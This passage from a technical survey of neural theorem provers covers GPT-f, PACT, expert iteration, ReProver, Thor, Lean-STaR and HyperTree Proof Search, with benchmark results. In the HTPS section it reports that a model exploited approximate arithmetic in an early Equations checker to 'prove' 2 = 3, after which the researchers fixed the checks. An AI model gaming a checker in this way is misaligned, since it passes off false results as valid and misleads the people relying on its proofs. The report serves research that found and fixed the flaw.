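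The last row changes both the number of attempts and their length, but the length made little difference. With four attempts, doubling the expansions from 128 to 256 raised the result from 47.21% to 47.29%. Each new attempt samples new tactics for the original goal. A longer search keeps the tactics it sampled for that goal at the start, so more expansions can't help if none of them leads to a proof.

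Christian Szegedy, one of the researchers behind HOList, replied to Polu that his group had tried a similar approach earlier that year. The results had seemed comparable to those of their existing prover, but the approach took so many more resources to run that they saw little point in it. The objection was reasonable at the time, but GPT-f had already produced proofs that Metamath's users wanted. They accepted 23 of them into the library because these were shorter than the existing ones.

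### Lean, and the shortage of human proofs

Han and colleagues moved GPT-f to Lean. They kept the training format, except that the text after GOAL now contains the whole proof state. The model receives all the open goals together, and the search stores them as one node.

A Lean tactic does more than a Metamath proof step, but there were far fewer Lean examples to train on, about 128,000 compared with three million for Metamath. A model trained on the Lean examples began to overfit almost immediately and proved 32.2% of 3,071 test theorems.

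The solution was proof artifact co-training, or PACT, which extracts more training examples from the proof terms that Lean builds. A program removes a piece of a finished proof term, and Lean can compute the goal that the piece proved. For example, one library proof shows that if integers a and b differ, then a − b is not 0. It assumes that a − b = 0 and uses a lemma to derive a = b, which is a contradiction. Removing the use of the lemma gives an example in which the goal is a = b, the hypotheses are a ≠ b and a − b = 0, and the answer is the removed piece.

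One proof contains many such pieces, and Han and colleagues turned them into nine tasks. For example, the model learns to predict the next lemma, the missing term, the statement that term proves, the hypotheses it uses, or the theorem's name. Together the tasks provide more than 20 million examples.

Training on all nine tasks alongside the human tactics raised the result from 32.2% to 48.4%. Pretraining on the tasks and then training only on the tactics gave 44.0%. Han and colleagues also tried stronger dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, but it reached just 33.6% without the extra tasks, so the model seems to have learned something from the proof terms. None of the tasks asks whether a goal is provable, which suggests that the gain came from better tactics, not better ranking.

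A random split of a library can overstate a prover's ability, because a test theorem may appear as a lemma in a training proof. Han and colleagues therefore also tested their model on 2,807 theorems added to Mathlib after they had collected their data. The model proved 37.1% of them, while a search over the fixed list of tactics in `tidy` proved 21.8%. On the original test set, the `tidy` search proved only 9.9%, and the model's lead was much larger. Many of the new theorems were trivial, and others used definitions that the model had never seen.

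### Predicting how long the proof will be

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) added a learned value to the Lean prover. Instead of P or N, the model predicts how many tactics it would take to finish the proof from a given state. There are 11 buckets. Bucket 0 is for states that the search never proved, bucket 1 is for proofs of more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 divide up the shorter proofs, with 10 for the shortest. If $p_b(s)$ is the predicted probability of bucket $b$ for state $s$, the value is

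$$v(s) = \frac{1}{\#B} \sum_{b=0}^{10} b \, p_b(s),$$

where $\#B$ is the number of buckets. As printed, this divides by 11, so a state that certainly belongs in bucket 10 would score 0.91. The paper's own example gives that state a score of 1, which requires dividing by 10. The search behaves the same way in either case, because a constant factor doesn't change the order of the queue.

The formula combines the chance of finding a proof with the proof's length. A state with a 50% chance of being in bucket 10 and a 50% chance of being in bucket 0 scores 0.5 after division by 10. A state that certainly has a proof, but one of more than 20 tactics, scores 0.1. The search tries the first state before the second, which makes sense if it takes little computation to find out whether that choice has failed.

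Predicting length worked only slightly better than predicting P or N. With one attempt at each statement, the model that predicted length proved 56.3% of Mathlib validation theorems and 28.5% of miniF2F validation problems, compared with 55.6% and 28.3% for the model that predicted P or N.

To get training data, Polu and colleagues used an initial model that ranked states by log-probability to run one search on each of about 25,000 Mathlib training theorems. From the successful searches, they took the tactics in the proofs and the proof sizes of all the states visited, including those left unproved. They then retrained the model on both.

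| Validation set | Log-probability | Learned value, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, pass@1 | 46.7% | 56.3% |
| Mathlib, pass@8 | 57.5% | 66.3% |
| miniF2F, pass@1 | 28.4% | 28.5% |
| miniF2F, pass@8 | 33.6% | 35.5% |

The 9.6-point gain on Mathlib may not come entirely from ranking, because the second model also trained on the proofs found by the first and may write better tactics. Polu and colleagues refer back to the Metamath experiment for a comparison that separates the effects of ranking and training. They report no Lean model that trained on the new proofs but still ranked goals by log-probability.

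On miniF2F the first-attempt result barely changed. Polu and colleagues conclude that a value function trained on Mathlib transfers poorly to competition problems. Short proofs might also be part of the explanation. The problems that symbolic search solved in the previous section took 1.8 tactics on average, and there are hardly any goals to rank when a single well-chosen `nlinarith` call finishes a problem.

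### Expert iteration

Searching for proofs and retraining on them can continue for many rounds. This is expert iteration, and each round in Polu and colleagues' version has three steps:

1. Search for proofs of the training statements with the current model.
2. Add the data from successful searches to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Retrain the initial model on everything collected so far, together with the human proofs.

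Each round of training starts from the same initial model, not the latest one. A state found in several searches appears once in the data, with its smallest proof size. The statements don't need human proofs because the search supplies the proofs.

Eight rounds on Mathlib's training theorems raised pass@1 on the validation set from 56.3% to 62.6%. The share of training theorems proved in a round rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and the average proof shrank from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. By the end, the model had produced more than 90% of its training data.

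More search would also have found more proofs, so Polu and colleagues tested whether retraining was a better use of the same compute. They compared expert iteration with a loop that kept searching with the same model, adjusting for the compute spent on retraining and on collecting training proofs. The total number of validation theorems proved grew faster with expert iteration.

A second experiment used 5,600 inequalities that a program had generated by combining well-known ones, such as Cauchy–Schwarz, up to six times. The model started with proofs of 100 easy inequalities made with only one combination. Expert iteration proved 6 of the 800 inequalities made with six combinations, while search alone proved none, however many rounds it ran. The success rate is tiny, but the result supports the idea that proofs of easier statements can help a model prove harder ones.

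That only works if there are easier statements to begin with. A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover that faces a statement far beyond its ability fails every time and learns nothing. Polu and colleagues therefore provided a curriculum, a set of statements of widely varying difficulty.

### Results on competition problems

For miniF2F, Polu and colleagues formalised 327 exercises, most of them from textbooks for mathematics contests. They added these and the inequalities to the Mathlib theorems and ran expert iteration on the whole collection. The prover solved 100 of the 327 exercises. Formalising by hand introduces errors. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, noticed that one exercise defined the function f twice and never defined g. Polu agreed that the mistake had made a moderately hard problem trivial.

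These are the results on the 244 miniF2F test problems:

| Prover | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 24.6% | 29.2% | not reported |
| Learned value, before expert iteration | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| Expert iteration on Mathlib | 27.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| Expert iteration on all statements | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

The final 36.6% is about twice what symbolic search over 17 tactics had achieved. Each search sampled 8 tactics per expansion for up to 512 expansions, so 64 attempts allow up to 262,144 tactics per problem, the same maximum as in GPT-f's final Metamath test. Expert iteration on all statements added 3.0 points at pass@64, and using Mathlib statements alone gave more than half of that gain.

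OpenAI's announcement, *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), reported a larger improvement, from 29.3% to 41.2%. Those figures match the results on the validation problems with eight attempts. On the test problems, also with eight attempts, the improvement was from 29.2% to 34.5%.

The prover could now supply the kind of hint that the symbolic provers had lacked. One problem, from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to prove that a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc for a triangle with sides a, b and c. The prover solved it with one call to `nlinarith`, adding the hints that the squares of b − a, c − b and a − c are non-negative, along with a redundant hint for c − a. Only the model trained on the full curriculum found a proof. In another problem, about whether ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!)/n! is always a perfect square, the prover correctly proposed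 n + 1 as the square root.

In brief experiments, larger models solved more problems per attempt but were slower to sample from, so a smaller model that made more attempts with the same compute often did better. Training on the full curriculum already took about 2,000 A100 GPU-days.

Polu and colleagues thought the main limitation was that their prover could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. It sometimes stated and proved an intermediate lemma before continuing, but these lemmas were usually shallow and did little to change the structure of the proof.

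## ReProver, Thor and Lean-STaR: helping the model write a better tactic

A prover like GPT-f gives its model the proof state and little else. To cite a lemma, the model has to recall the name from training, and it writes the tactic without reasoning first. Three provers from 2022 to 2024 were designed to make this easier. ReProver looks up lemmas and adds them to the model's input, Thor uses a hammer to choose the lemmas, and Lean-STaR has the model explain its next step in ordinary language before writing the tactic.

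### ReProver: looking up lemmas

Take the theorem that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n. The human proof in Lean treats n = 0 separately. In the other case, unfolding the definition of `gcd` leaves this goal, where % gives the remainder of a division:

$$\gcd((n+1) \,\%\, (n+1),\; n+1) = n+1.$$

The library lemma `mod_self` states that n % n = 0. The tactic `rewrite mod_self` turns the goal into gcd(0, n + 1) = n + 1, and another library lemma closes it. A model that sees only the goal has to recall the name `mod_self`. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReProver, which searches the library for such lemmas and gives them to the model along with the goal. The model can then copy the name, but it can still use a lemma it remembers.

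ReProver searches the library for premises, the lemmas and definitions that a proof can cite, using a network that turns text into vectors. It retrieves the 100 premises whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the proof state's vector. It computes the premises' vectors in advance, so each new state requires only one run of the network.

A proof can cite only premises that appear earlier in its file or in imported files. LeanDojo, the toolkit Yang and colleagues released with ReProver, identifies which premises are accessible to each theorem. This reduces the number of candidate premises from 130,262 to 33,160 on average.

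To train the retriever, Yang and colleagues paired each proof state with a premise from the human's next tactic and three premises which that tactic didn't use. One of the three came from the same file as the correct premise, because an early version often found the right file but the wrong lemma. With $b$ states in a training batch and $n$ wrong premises for each, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{b}\;\sum_{j=1}^{b(n+1)} \left(l_{ij} - \cos(s_i, p_j)\right)^2,$$

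where $l_{ij}$ is 1 if premise $p_j$ is correct for state $s_i$ and 0 if not. Training therefore pushes the similarity of correct pairs towards 1 and of all other pairs towards 0. Each state also serves as a test for the other states' premises, so a batch of 8 states compares each one with 32 premises.

On average, the retriever's top ten results included 38.4% of the premises in the human tactic, compared with 17.2% for a standard keyword search. The figure fell to 33.1% when the retriever was trained without wrong premises from the same file. Only 10 to 15 of the 100 retrieved premises fit in the tactic model's input, because the model reads text byte by byte.

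### Testing on lemmas absent from training

Mathlib contains many near-duplicate theorems. For example, two quaternion lemmas have the same proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can prove the test lemma by repeating the proof it memorised. Yang and colleagues therefore made a second split, in which the human proof of every test theorem uses at least one premise that no training proof uses.

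Each system gets one attempt of up to ten minutes per theorem, and each split has 2,000 test theorems. ReProver and the version without retrieval both use best-first search.

| Prover | Random split | Split with unseen premises |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 writing the tactics | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Retrieval added 3.6 points on the random split and 3.1 on the harder one. Without retrieval, the model still proved 23.2% of the theorems in the harder split, though it had never seen a proof that used the key premise. Theorems often have more than one proof, and tactics such as `simp` can find some lemmas by themselves. Retrieval was also less accurate on this split, with only 27.6% of the correct premises in the top ten. In Lean 4, retrieval added 4.1 points on the random split and 3.7 on the harder one.

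Retrieval helps most when the library already contains the theorem to be proved. One undergraduate exercise is to prove that the product of the nonzero elements of a finite field is −1. Mathlib has this theorem, and ReProver's whole proof simply cites it. The version without retrieval did not find this proof.

Competition problems depend less on such lemmas. ReProver solved 26.5% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt at each, only slightly more than the 25.9% that Polu and colleagues' prover solved before expert iteration. The older score may be too low, because Yang and colleagues found that the older prover's interface to Lean rejected 21.1% of correct human proofs, compared with 1.4% for LeanDojo.

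A prover without retrieval did slightly better than ReProver, solving 29.8% of miniF2F. Vishwakarma and Mishra (2023), in *Enhancing Neural Theorem Proving through Data Augmentation and Dynamic Sampling Method*, started from the same pretrained model as ReProver. They split tactics that cite several lemmas, such as `rw [h1, h2]`, into tactics that cite one each, which gave the model about 144,000 more examples of when to use a lemma. Their search also tried more tactics per goal at the beginning than near the time limit. The result shows that a small model could reach this level without retrieval, but the two provers' settings differed, so we can't conclude that extra examples are better than retrieval.

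### Retrieval for a whole proof

ReProver looks for lemmas that help with the next tactic, but by 2026 newer systems were looking for all the lemmas a proof needs. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible over the integers when p is prime. This polynomial is cyclotomic, and Mathlib already has a theorem that cyclotomic polynomials are irreducible, but the problem never uses the word "cyclotomic". In LeanSearch v2, a language model sketches a proof, searches for a lemma for each step, and revises the sketch if the library can't support it.

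Gao and colleagues tested it on 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib. Its top ten results covered 46.1% of the lemmas needed, counting interchangeable lemmas once, while ReProver's covered 5.5%. They attribute the gap to the fact that ReProver's retriever was never meant to plan a whole proof.

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems and let it revise each proof up to eight times. It solved 4 without retrieval and 20 with LeanSearch v2. This gain is much larger than ReProver's, probably because advanced algebra relies heavily on existing theorems. Stronger agents may need good retrieval less because, as Gao and colleagues note, they can rephrase a failed search many times or prove the missing lemma themselves.

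### Thor: leaving the lemmas to a hammer

A year before ReProver, *Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) addressed the same problem in Isabelle. Steps written by its language model advanced the proof only 1.9% of the time when they cited lemmas, compared with 28.2% when they did not. Isabelle already had a good tool for choosing lemmas, the hammer Sledgehammer, so Thor let the model call it.

Their example is the proof that √2 is irrational. It assumes that √2 = a/b in lowest terms and derives 2b² = a². The next steps claim that a is even and justify the claim:

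```
then have "even a"
  by (smt (z3) even_power oddE)
```

The justification names a solver and two lemmas about even and odd numbers. Thor's model writes a special marker in place of this justification, and Thor then runs Sledgehammer on the goal.

To create the training data, a program runs the hammer on every proof state in the human proofs. If the hammer succeeds, the program replaces the human's step with the marker; otherwise it leaves the step alone. In Isabelle, steps that use `metis`, `meson` or `smt` almost always come from Sledgehammer, so the program can replace them without running the hammer. The model learns when the hammer is likely to work, but not which lemmas to choose.

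Jiang and colleagues also trained a version on the original steps and called Sledgehammer whenever the model's output contained one of those three keywords. It proved 55.4% of the theorems in a test set from Isabelle's libraries, compared with 57.0% for the standard version. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having Sledgehammer available during the search, and only a little from simplifying what the model has to learn.

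| System | Isabelle library theorems | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% | 10.4% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Solved by either one alone | 48.8% | 27.5% |
| Thor | 57.0% | 29.9% |

Thor's success rate was 8.2 percentage points higher on library theorems, and 2.4 points (about six problems) higher on miniF2F, than that of the model and the hammer run separately, counting a theorem as proved if either succeeded. Some proofs need both, such as that of a library theorem stating that removing the largest element from a certain kind of tree reduces its size by one. The model chose the induction, which hammers handle poorly, and simplified some of the cases. Sledgehammer then proved what was left.

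Thor proved 29.9% of the miniF2F problems, nearly matching the 29.6% that Polu and colleagues had reached in Lean with expert iteration. Thor needed far less computation, but the two provers used different proof assistants, so a close comparison is unreliable.

Lean had no general-purpose hammer until *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanHammer. Like ReProver, LeanHammer uses a neural retriever, but it needs different training data because a hammer has to finish the goal, while ReProver only learned from the lemmas named in the next tactic. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their retriever on all the lemmas used in a theorem's proof, including those that tactics such as `simp` used without naming them. LeanHammer proved 21% more goals with this retriever than with existing ones. It usually takes less than ten seconds and works as an ordinary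 tactic, so a Lean prover can now call a hammer, as Thor did in Isabelle.

### Lean-STaR: a thought before each tactic

Human proofs in Lean record the tactics but rarely the reasons for them. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Lean-STaR*, trained a model to write a short explanation, which they call a thought, before each tactic. One of their training examples has this goal:

$$\neg(n \neq 0 \land a \neq 0) \iff n = 0 \lor a = 0.$$

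According to the thought, if two statements are not both true, then at least one is false, and the negated inequalities then simplify. The tactic is `simp only [not_and_or, ne_eq, not_not]`, whose three lemmas perform these steps.

No large collection of such thoughts existed, and GPT-4 was not good at producing the right reasoning from the goal alone. Lin and colleagues therefore also gave it the human's tactic and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. They told GPT-4 to start from the goal, write no more than about two sentences, and avoid mentioning the tactic or its lemmas. These rules matter because the trained model has to write its thought before choosing a tactic.

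Lin and colleagues started with InternLM2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on about 231,000 ordinary pairs of states and tactics. They then trained it on 52,438 examples that included thoughts generated by GPT-4, which produced Lean-CoT. They turned Lean-CoT into Lean-STaR through two rounds of expert iteration, which kept both the thoughts and the tactics from successful proofs.

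Nothing in this process checks the thoughts. In one published proof, the thought contains an arithmetic mistake, but the proof is still correct because `nlinarith` does the calculation.

### Why best-first search stopped working

Many different thoughts can lead to the same tactic. The probability of tactic $a$ in state $s$ is therefore a sum over all possible thoughts $t$:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid s)\,P(a \mid t, s).$$

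A search can't compute this sum over thoughts because it works with one thought at a time, and unusual wording in that thought can make a good step look improbable. Lin and colleagues' search ranked states by average log-probability per token, which they suspect is unreliable when the text includes a thought. If a thought has 40 tokens and the tactic has 10, for example, four-fifths of the tokens being averaged come from the thought.

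Lean-STaR replaced the search with 32 independent attempts at each problem, so it has no queue and does no ranking. Each attempt starts from the theorem and samples a thought and a tactic. If Lean accepts the tactic, the attempt continues from the new state and never goes back. If Lean rejects it, the model tries again from the same state. The attempt ends when the proof is complete or the model has written 50 tactics.

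The table shows results on the miniF2F test problems. Every method could try up to 1,600 tactics per problem. Beam search, which usually generates the tactics for Lin and colleagues' best-first search, looks for the most probable texts instead of sampling at random.

| Model | Best-first, beam search | Best-first, sampled tactics | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics only | 30.7% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
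| Lean-CoT | 25.4% | 27.0% | 32.8% |
| Lean-STaR | 26.2% | 29.5% | 34.8% |

Thoughts appear to make the prover worse with best-first search, but they raise the result by 5.3 points with independent attempts. The model without thoughts performs about equally well with all three methods, so ranking states by probability barely helped it at this budget.

Expert iteration accounts for only part of the improvement. After one round, the model with thoughts solved 34.0%, while a model trained the same way without thoughts solved 30.7%. Thoughts also help more as the number of attempts increases. With a single attempt, Lean-STaR solved 21.7% and the tactics-only model 20.9%, but with 64 attempts they solved 36.1% and 30.3%. Lin and colleagues suggest that thoughts make the attempts more varied, which fits this pattern.

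With a stronger version of InternLM2 and 64 attempts, adding thoughts raised the result from 43.4% to 46.3%. Whole-proof generators such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 soon exceeded this result. Later provers kept the informal reasoning but used it to plan lemmas and whole proofs, as described in another section.

### Tools for people who write proofs

*Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) made ReProver available inside Lean, where it can suggest a tactic, list relevant lemmas or search for a complete proof. The proof search builds on Aesop, supplementing its fixed rules with tactics the model writes for the current goal.

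Song and colleagues tested the tool on 168 theorems from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*. They simulated a user who enters the book's proof one tactic at a time and, before entering each tactic, asks the tool to finish the proof. If the tool succeeds after the user has entered two tactics of an eight-tactic proof, it has automated 75% of the steps.

| Tool | Steps automated, on average | Theorems proved without help |
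|---|---|---|
| Aesop | 40.1% | 24.4% |
| Lean Copilot, one suggested tactic | 58.3% | 45.2% |
| Lean Copilot, proof search | 74.2% | 63.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Aesop, which relies on users to add their own rules but ran with only the defaults. The simulated user always knew the next correct tactic, so the experiment also doesn't measure how much time a real person would save.

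ReProver is now small and old, and LeanDojo-v2, a newer toolkit by Hsiang and colleagues, supports many other models. The toolkit extracts theorems and proofs from a Lean project and can use them to fine-tune any model in the public Hugging Face collection, either on human-written tactics or by reinforcement learning. It can also continue training ReProver's retriever on one project after another, starting with the projects that have the most easy theorems.

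LeanDojo-v2 offers depth-first search, Monte Carlo tree search and whole-proof generation. Users can connect to models too large for their own computers, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 671 billion parameters. An accompanying editor, Lean4Code, lets mathematicians use these functions without writing the setup code themselves.

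## HyperTree Proof Search: valuing a goal by all the subgoals it needs

GPT-f's learned value doesn't account for goals further up the tree, so the search can work on a promising goal while another goal that the same proof needs is hopeless. Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta AI, designed HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS) to avoid this. HTPS picks a whole candidate proof at a time, works on all its unfinished parts, and bases the theorem's value on those parts together. Their prover, Evariste, is built around HTPS.

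### Following every subgoal

HTPS is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero used for chess and Go. Each pass of the ordinary version follows a single path from the root to a node it has not yet expanded. This version can be applied to proofs, roughly as Holophrasm does, by treating the search as a game in which one player chooses a tactic and the other replies with the subgoal that looks hardest.

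A game-playing program can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies, but a proof has to cover every subgoal. Suppose a tactic leaves two subgoals, A with an estimated value of 0.3 and B with 0.9, but B is unprovable. A search that follows the harder-looking subgoal keeps working on A, and all of that work is useless because the tactic also needs B to be proved.

HTPS explores both A and B in the same pass. This is practical because most tactics leave only one or two subgoals. In chess, following every possible reply would take far too much computation. Following a single path can still work if the search chooses the subgoal more carefully. *Aristotle* (2025), a later prover covered below, accounts for the uncertainty of each estimate when it looks for the hardest subgoal.

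Lample and colleagues point out that GPT-f's best-first search can jump between candidate proofs, and that ranking by log-probability can favour shallow goals. HTPS instead values a candidate proof by what remains to be proved, so one with thirty finished steps and one open goal valued at 0.9 has a value of 0.9.

In practice, HTPS combines this basic rule with a depth penalty, which it picks at random for each search from four possible settings. Three of the four reduce values with depth.

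### One pass through the search

HTPS repeats three phases until it finds a proof or reaches its limit:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the theorem, choose one tactic for each goal and go down into all its subgoals. Stop when every branch ends at a solved goal or one that the search has not yet expanded.
2. **Expansion.** Sample tactics for every unexpanded leaf, run them in the proof assistant, and store the new subgoals.
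3. **Back-propagation.** Give each leaf a value and pass the values back up to the theorem.

Selection produces a partial proof tree, and proving all its open leaves would prove the theorem. If a chosen tactic leads back to a goal above it, HTPS deletes the tactic and restarts selection from the root. This can discard a valid proof, because the same tactic might have been useful in another tree. After expansion, HTPS also removes any tactic that leads to an invalid goal.

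For the third phase, let $T$ be the selected tree. A leaf $g$ has the value $v_T(g) = 1$ if expansion solved it and 0 if every sampled tactic failed. Otherwise a critic, the model that estimates whether the prover can prove a goal, supplies $v_T(g) = c_\theta(g)$. For a goal further up, where the search chose tactic $t$, the value is the product over the subgoals:

$$v_T(g) = \prod_{c \,\in\, \text{children}(g,t)} v_T(c).$$

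Lample and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem g. The selected tactic leaves the subgoals g0 and g1. The tactic chosen for g0 leaves g2 and g3, and the one for g1 leaves g4. Expansion solves g2, and the critic gives g3 a value of 0.1 and g4 a value of 0.4.

```
g             0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04
├── g0        1 × 0.1 = 0.1
│   ├── g2    1      (solved)
│   └── g3    0.1    (critic)
└── g1        0.4
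    └── g4    0.4    (critic)
```

The theorem's value is 0.04, the product of the values of the three leaves. The low value of g3 reduces the values of g0 and g but leaves g1 at 0.4, since g1 doesn't depend on g3. If another candidate proof also needs g1, the search can reuse its earlier results for g1.

HTPS keeps two numbers for each goal and tactic, the visit count $N(g,t)$ and the total value $W(g,t)$. Each pass adds 1 to the first and $v_T(g)$ to the second, and the estimated value of the tactic is the average:

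$$Q(g,t) = \frac{W(g,t)}{N(g,t)}.$$

In the example, the theorem's tactic had one earlier visit with a value of 0.5. After this pass, it has two visits and a total value of 0.54, so its average falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

### Choosing which tactic to follow

The average alone would be a poor guide early on, when it rests on one or two visits. HTPS therefore combines it with the policy's prior, the probability $P(t \mid g)$ that the model gives the tactic. For Lean and Metamath, it uses AlphaZero's rule, known as PUCT, and selects the tactic with the highest value of

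$$Q(g,t) + c \, P(t \mid g)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{t'} N(g,t')}}{1 + N(g,t)}.$$

The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is larger for tactics to which the policy assigns high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often. An untried tactic starts with $Q = 0.5$.

The theorem in the example has three tactics, and the search chose t1. The visits and values below come from the example, but the priors and $c = 1$ are assumptions for illustration.

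| Tactic | Prior | Visits before the pass | Q before | Score before | Q after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| t1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| t2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The search first follows t1, which has the highest prior. The poor result lowers t1's score, so the next pass tries t2, even though the policy gave it the lowest prior. If t2 also gives a poor result, the search can return to t1.

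Running the models on one goal at a time would be slow, so HTPS makes several selections before expanding any goals. It temporarily counts each selection as a visit without a reward, which lowers the scores of the tactics in that selection and makes the next selection more likely to choose a different tree.

### When subgoals are not independent

The product would be the probability of proving all the subgoals if the critic's estimates were accurate and the outcomes were independent. Lample and colleagues assume independence for simplicity. Goals that share a metavariable would violate this assumption most seriously, but HTPS keeps those in a single node.

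Subgoals often succeed or fail together. Suppose a proof splits into four cases, all of which need the same trick, and the model has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance of proving all four is then close to 50%, but multiplying the four chances gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Another tactic that leaves a single goal with a 10% chance would therefore score higher. The product can also count the same goal twice if it occurs in two branches, although one proof would be enough for both.

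Taking the lowest subgoal value instead of the product is correct if success on the hardest subgoal guarantees success on the others, but too optimistic if the outcomes are independent. *Reap* (2026), a Lean prover inspired by AlphaProof, uses a version of this rule. Its critic estimates how much work remains in a proof, and the hardest unresolved subgoal determines the estimate for a tactic.

*LEVER* (2026) adds up the costs of the subgoals and looks for the proof with the lowest total. This is closely related to HTPS's rule, because if the cost of a goal is $-\log v$, adding costs gives the same ranking as multiplying values. However, LEVER's costs need not be probabilities. Adding them makes sense as a measure of effort even when the subgoals' chances of success are related, because the prover still has to work on each subgoal.

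### Training the critic on unfinished goals

The critic and the policy share the weights of one transformer. As in GPT-f, the value is the probability of a single token, in this case one meaning "provable", but the training targets differ from GPT-f's.

Lample and colleagues use the term hard critic for a model trained, like GPT-f, on 0-or-1 labels that count every unfinished goal as a failure. Their own soft target is 1 for solved goals and 0 for invalid ones. For an unfinished goal with enough visits, it is

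$$c(g) = \frac{W(g,t^*)}{N(g,t^*)},$$

where $t^*$ is the tactic that the selection rule favours at the end. A goal whose favoured tactic averages 0.27 therefore gets a target of 0.27 instead of 0. This lets the model learn from partial progress. The average itself comes partly from the critic's earlier estimates, so mistakes can feed back into training, although solved goals provide a check.

Training and searching happen at the same time. Many provers run searches in parallel and send their results to the machines that train the model. In the main setting, each prover receives the updated weights every five minutes, whereas the expert iteration described earlier completes a whole round of searches before retraining. The training data includes human proofs throughout.

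Lample and colleagues tested the effect of update frequency in Equations, an environment they had built for proving identities and inequalities with elementary rules. It has no human proofs. The model first learns from synthetic theorems, then attempts 160 real identities, such as sin(2π + x) = sin(x), during online training. Updating the model every five minutes worked better than every hour or every six hours. In the main Equations experiment, the model with online training solved 91.3% of the identities, while a model without it never solved more than 36%, even with a similar number of attempts.

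An early version of Equations checked constants with approximate arithmetic, and the model learned to exploit this. It "proved" 2 = 3 by applying functions to both sides until both were so small that the computer rounded them to 0. Lample and colleagues then restricted these checks to exact calculations with rational numbers.

### Learning only from the shortest proofs

A search often finds several proofs of the same goal, including some with unnecessary steps. Lample and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which tactics to train on. The Metamath figures are for eight attempts at each validation theorem. The Equations figures give the share of identities solved at least once during training.

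| Tactics used for training | Metamath | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| From well-visited goals, proved or not | 51.6% | 37.5% |
| From all proofs of every solved goal | 61.2% | 40.6% |
| From a minimal proof of every solved goal | 65.0% | 78.1% |
| From all proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 37.5% |
| From a minimal proof of the theorem | 68.6% | 71.3% |

Training on minimal proofs of solved goals, instead of all their proofs, almost doubled the Equations result. The model's first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) took 353 steps, and it later found one with 69. Training on every proof would also have taught it to imitate the roughly 280 unnecessary steps.

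A minimal proof is the one with the fewest steps in Metamath and Equations, and the one that takes the least processor time in Lean. After three days, the model had solved 50.4% of the miniF2F validation problems when minimizing time and 47.5% when minimizing depth. Minimizing time also made the model use `rewrite` about three times as often and the slower `simp` less often, and lowered the tactic timeout rate by 40%.

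### How much the critic contributed

Lample and colleagues removed the critic by giving every open leaf a value of 0.5 and dropping the critic's training objective. They also tested the hard critic and a version with fixed search settings. HTPS normally draws settings such as the number of tactics per goal and the exploration constant at random for each search.

| Version | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
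|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| No critic | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |
| Hard critic | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| Fixed search settings | 69.8% | 56.2% | 73.8% |

The critic added 3.8 points on Metamath's validation theorems and 12.5 on the Equations identities. Online training included the statements of both. The critic also added 5.2 points on Metamath's test theorems, whose statements were not in online training.

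Even without a critic, the search favors trees with fewer open leaves. Each open leaf has a value of 0.5, so a tree with three gets 0.5³ = 0.125 and a tree with one gets 0.5. The experiment therefore measures what learned values add to counting open leaves, and doesn't show what the rest of HTPS contributes. Because the policy and critic share weights, training the critic may also have improved the tactics.

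The hard critic barely hurt results on Metamath but did worse than no critic on Equations. Lample and colleagues conclude that setting every unfinished goal to 0 is too pessimistic. The comparison with the soft critic supports this, since the model proved 101 identities with the hard critic and 125 with the soft one. The comparison with no critic is much weaker evidence, because the hard critic's 63.1% is only four identities below the 65.6% reached without a critic. Each result comes from a single training run, so small gaps, such as the one between random and fixed settings on Metamath, may be noise.

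### Evariste compared with GPT-f

The miniF2F comparison uses the Lean version of GPT-f that Polu and colleagues trained with expert iteration. Both provers made 64 attempts per problem.

| Prover | Competition statements used in training | miniF2F test | Training, in A100-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evariste before online training | none | 35.3% | 50 |
| GPT-f | 327 curriculum exercises | 36.6% | 2,000 |
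| Evariste, one day | 327 curriculum exercises | 38.9% | 230 |
| Evariste, seven days | 327 curriculum exercises | 40.6% | 1,620 |
| Evariste, validation version | miniF2F validation problems | 41.0% | 1,360 |

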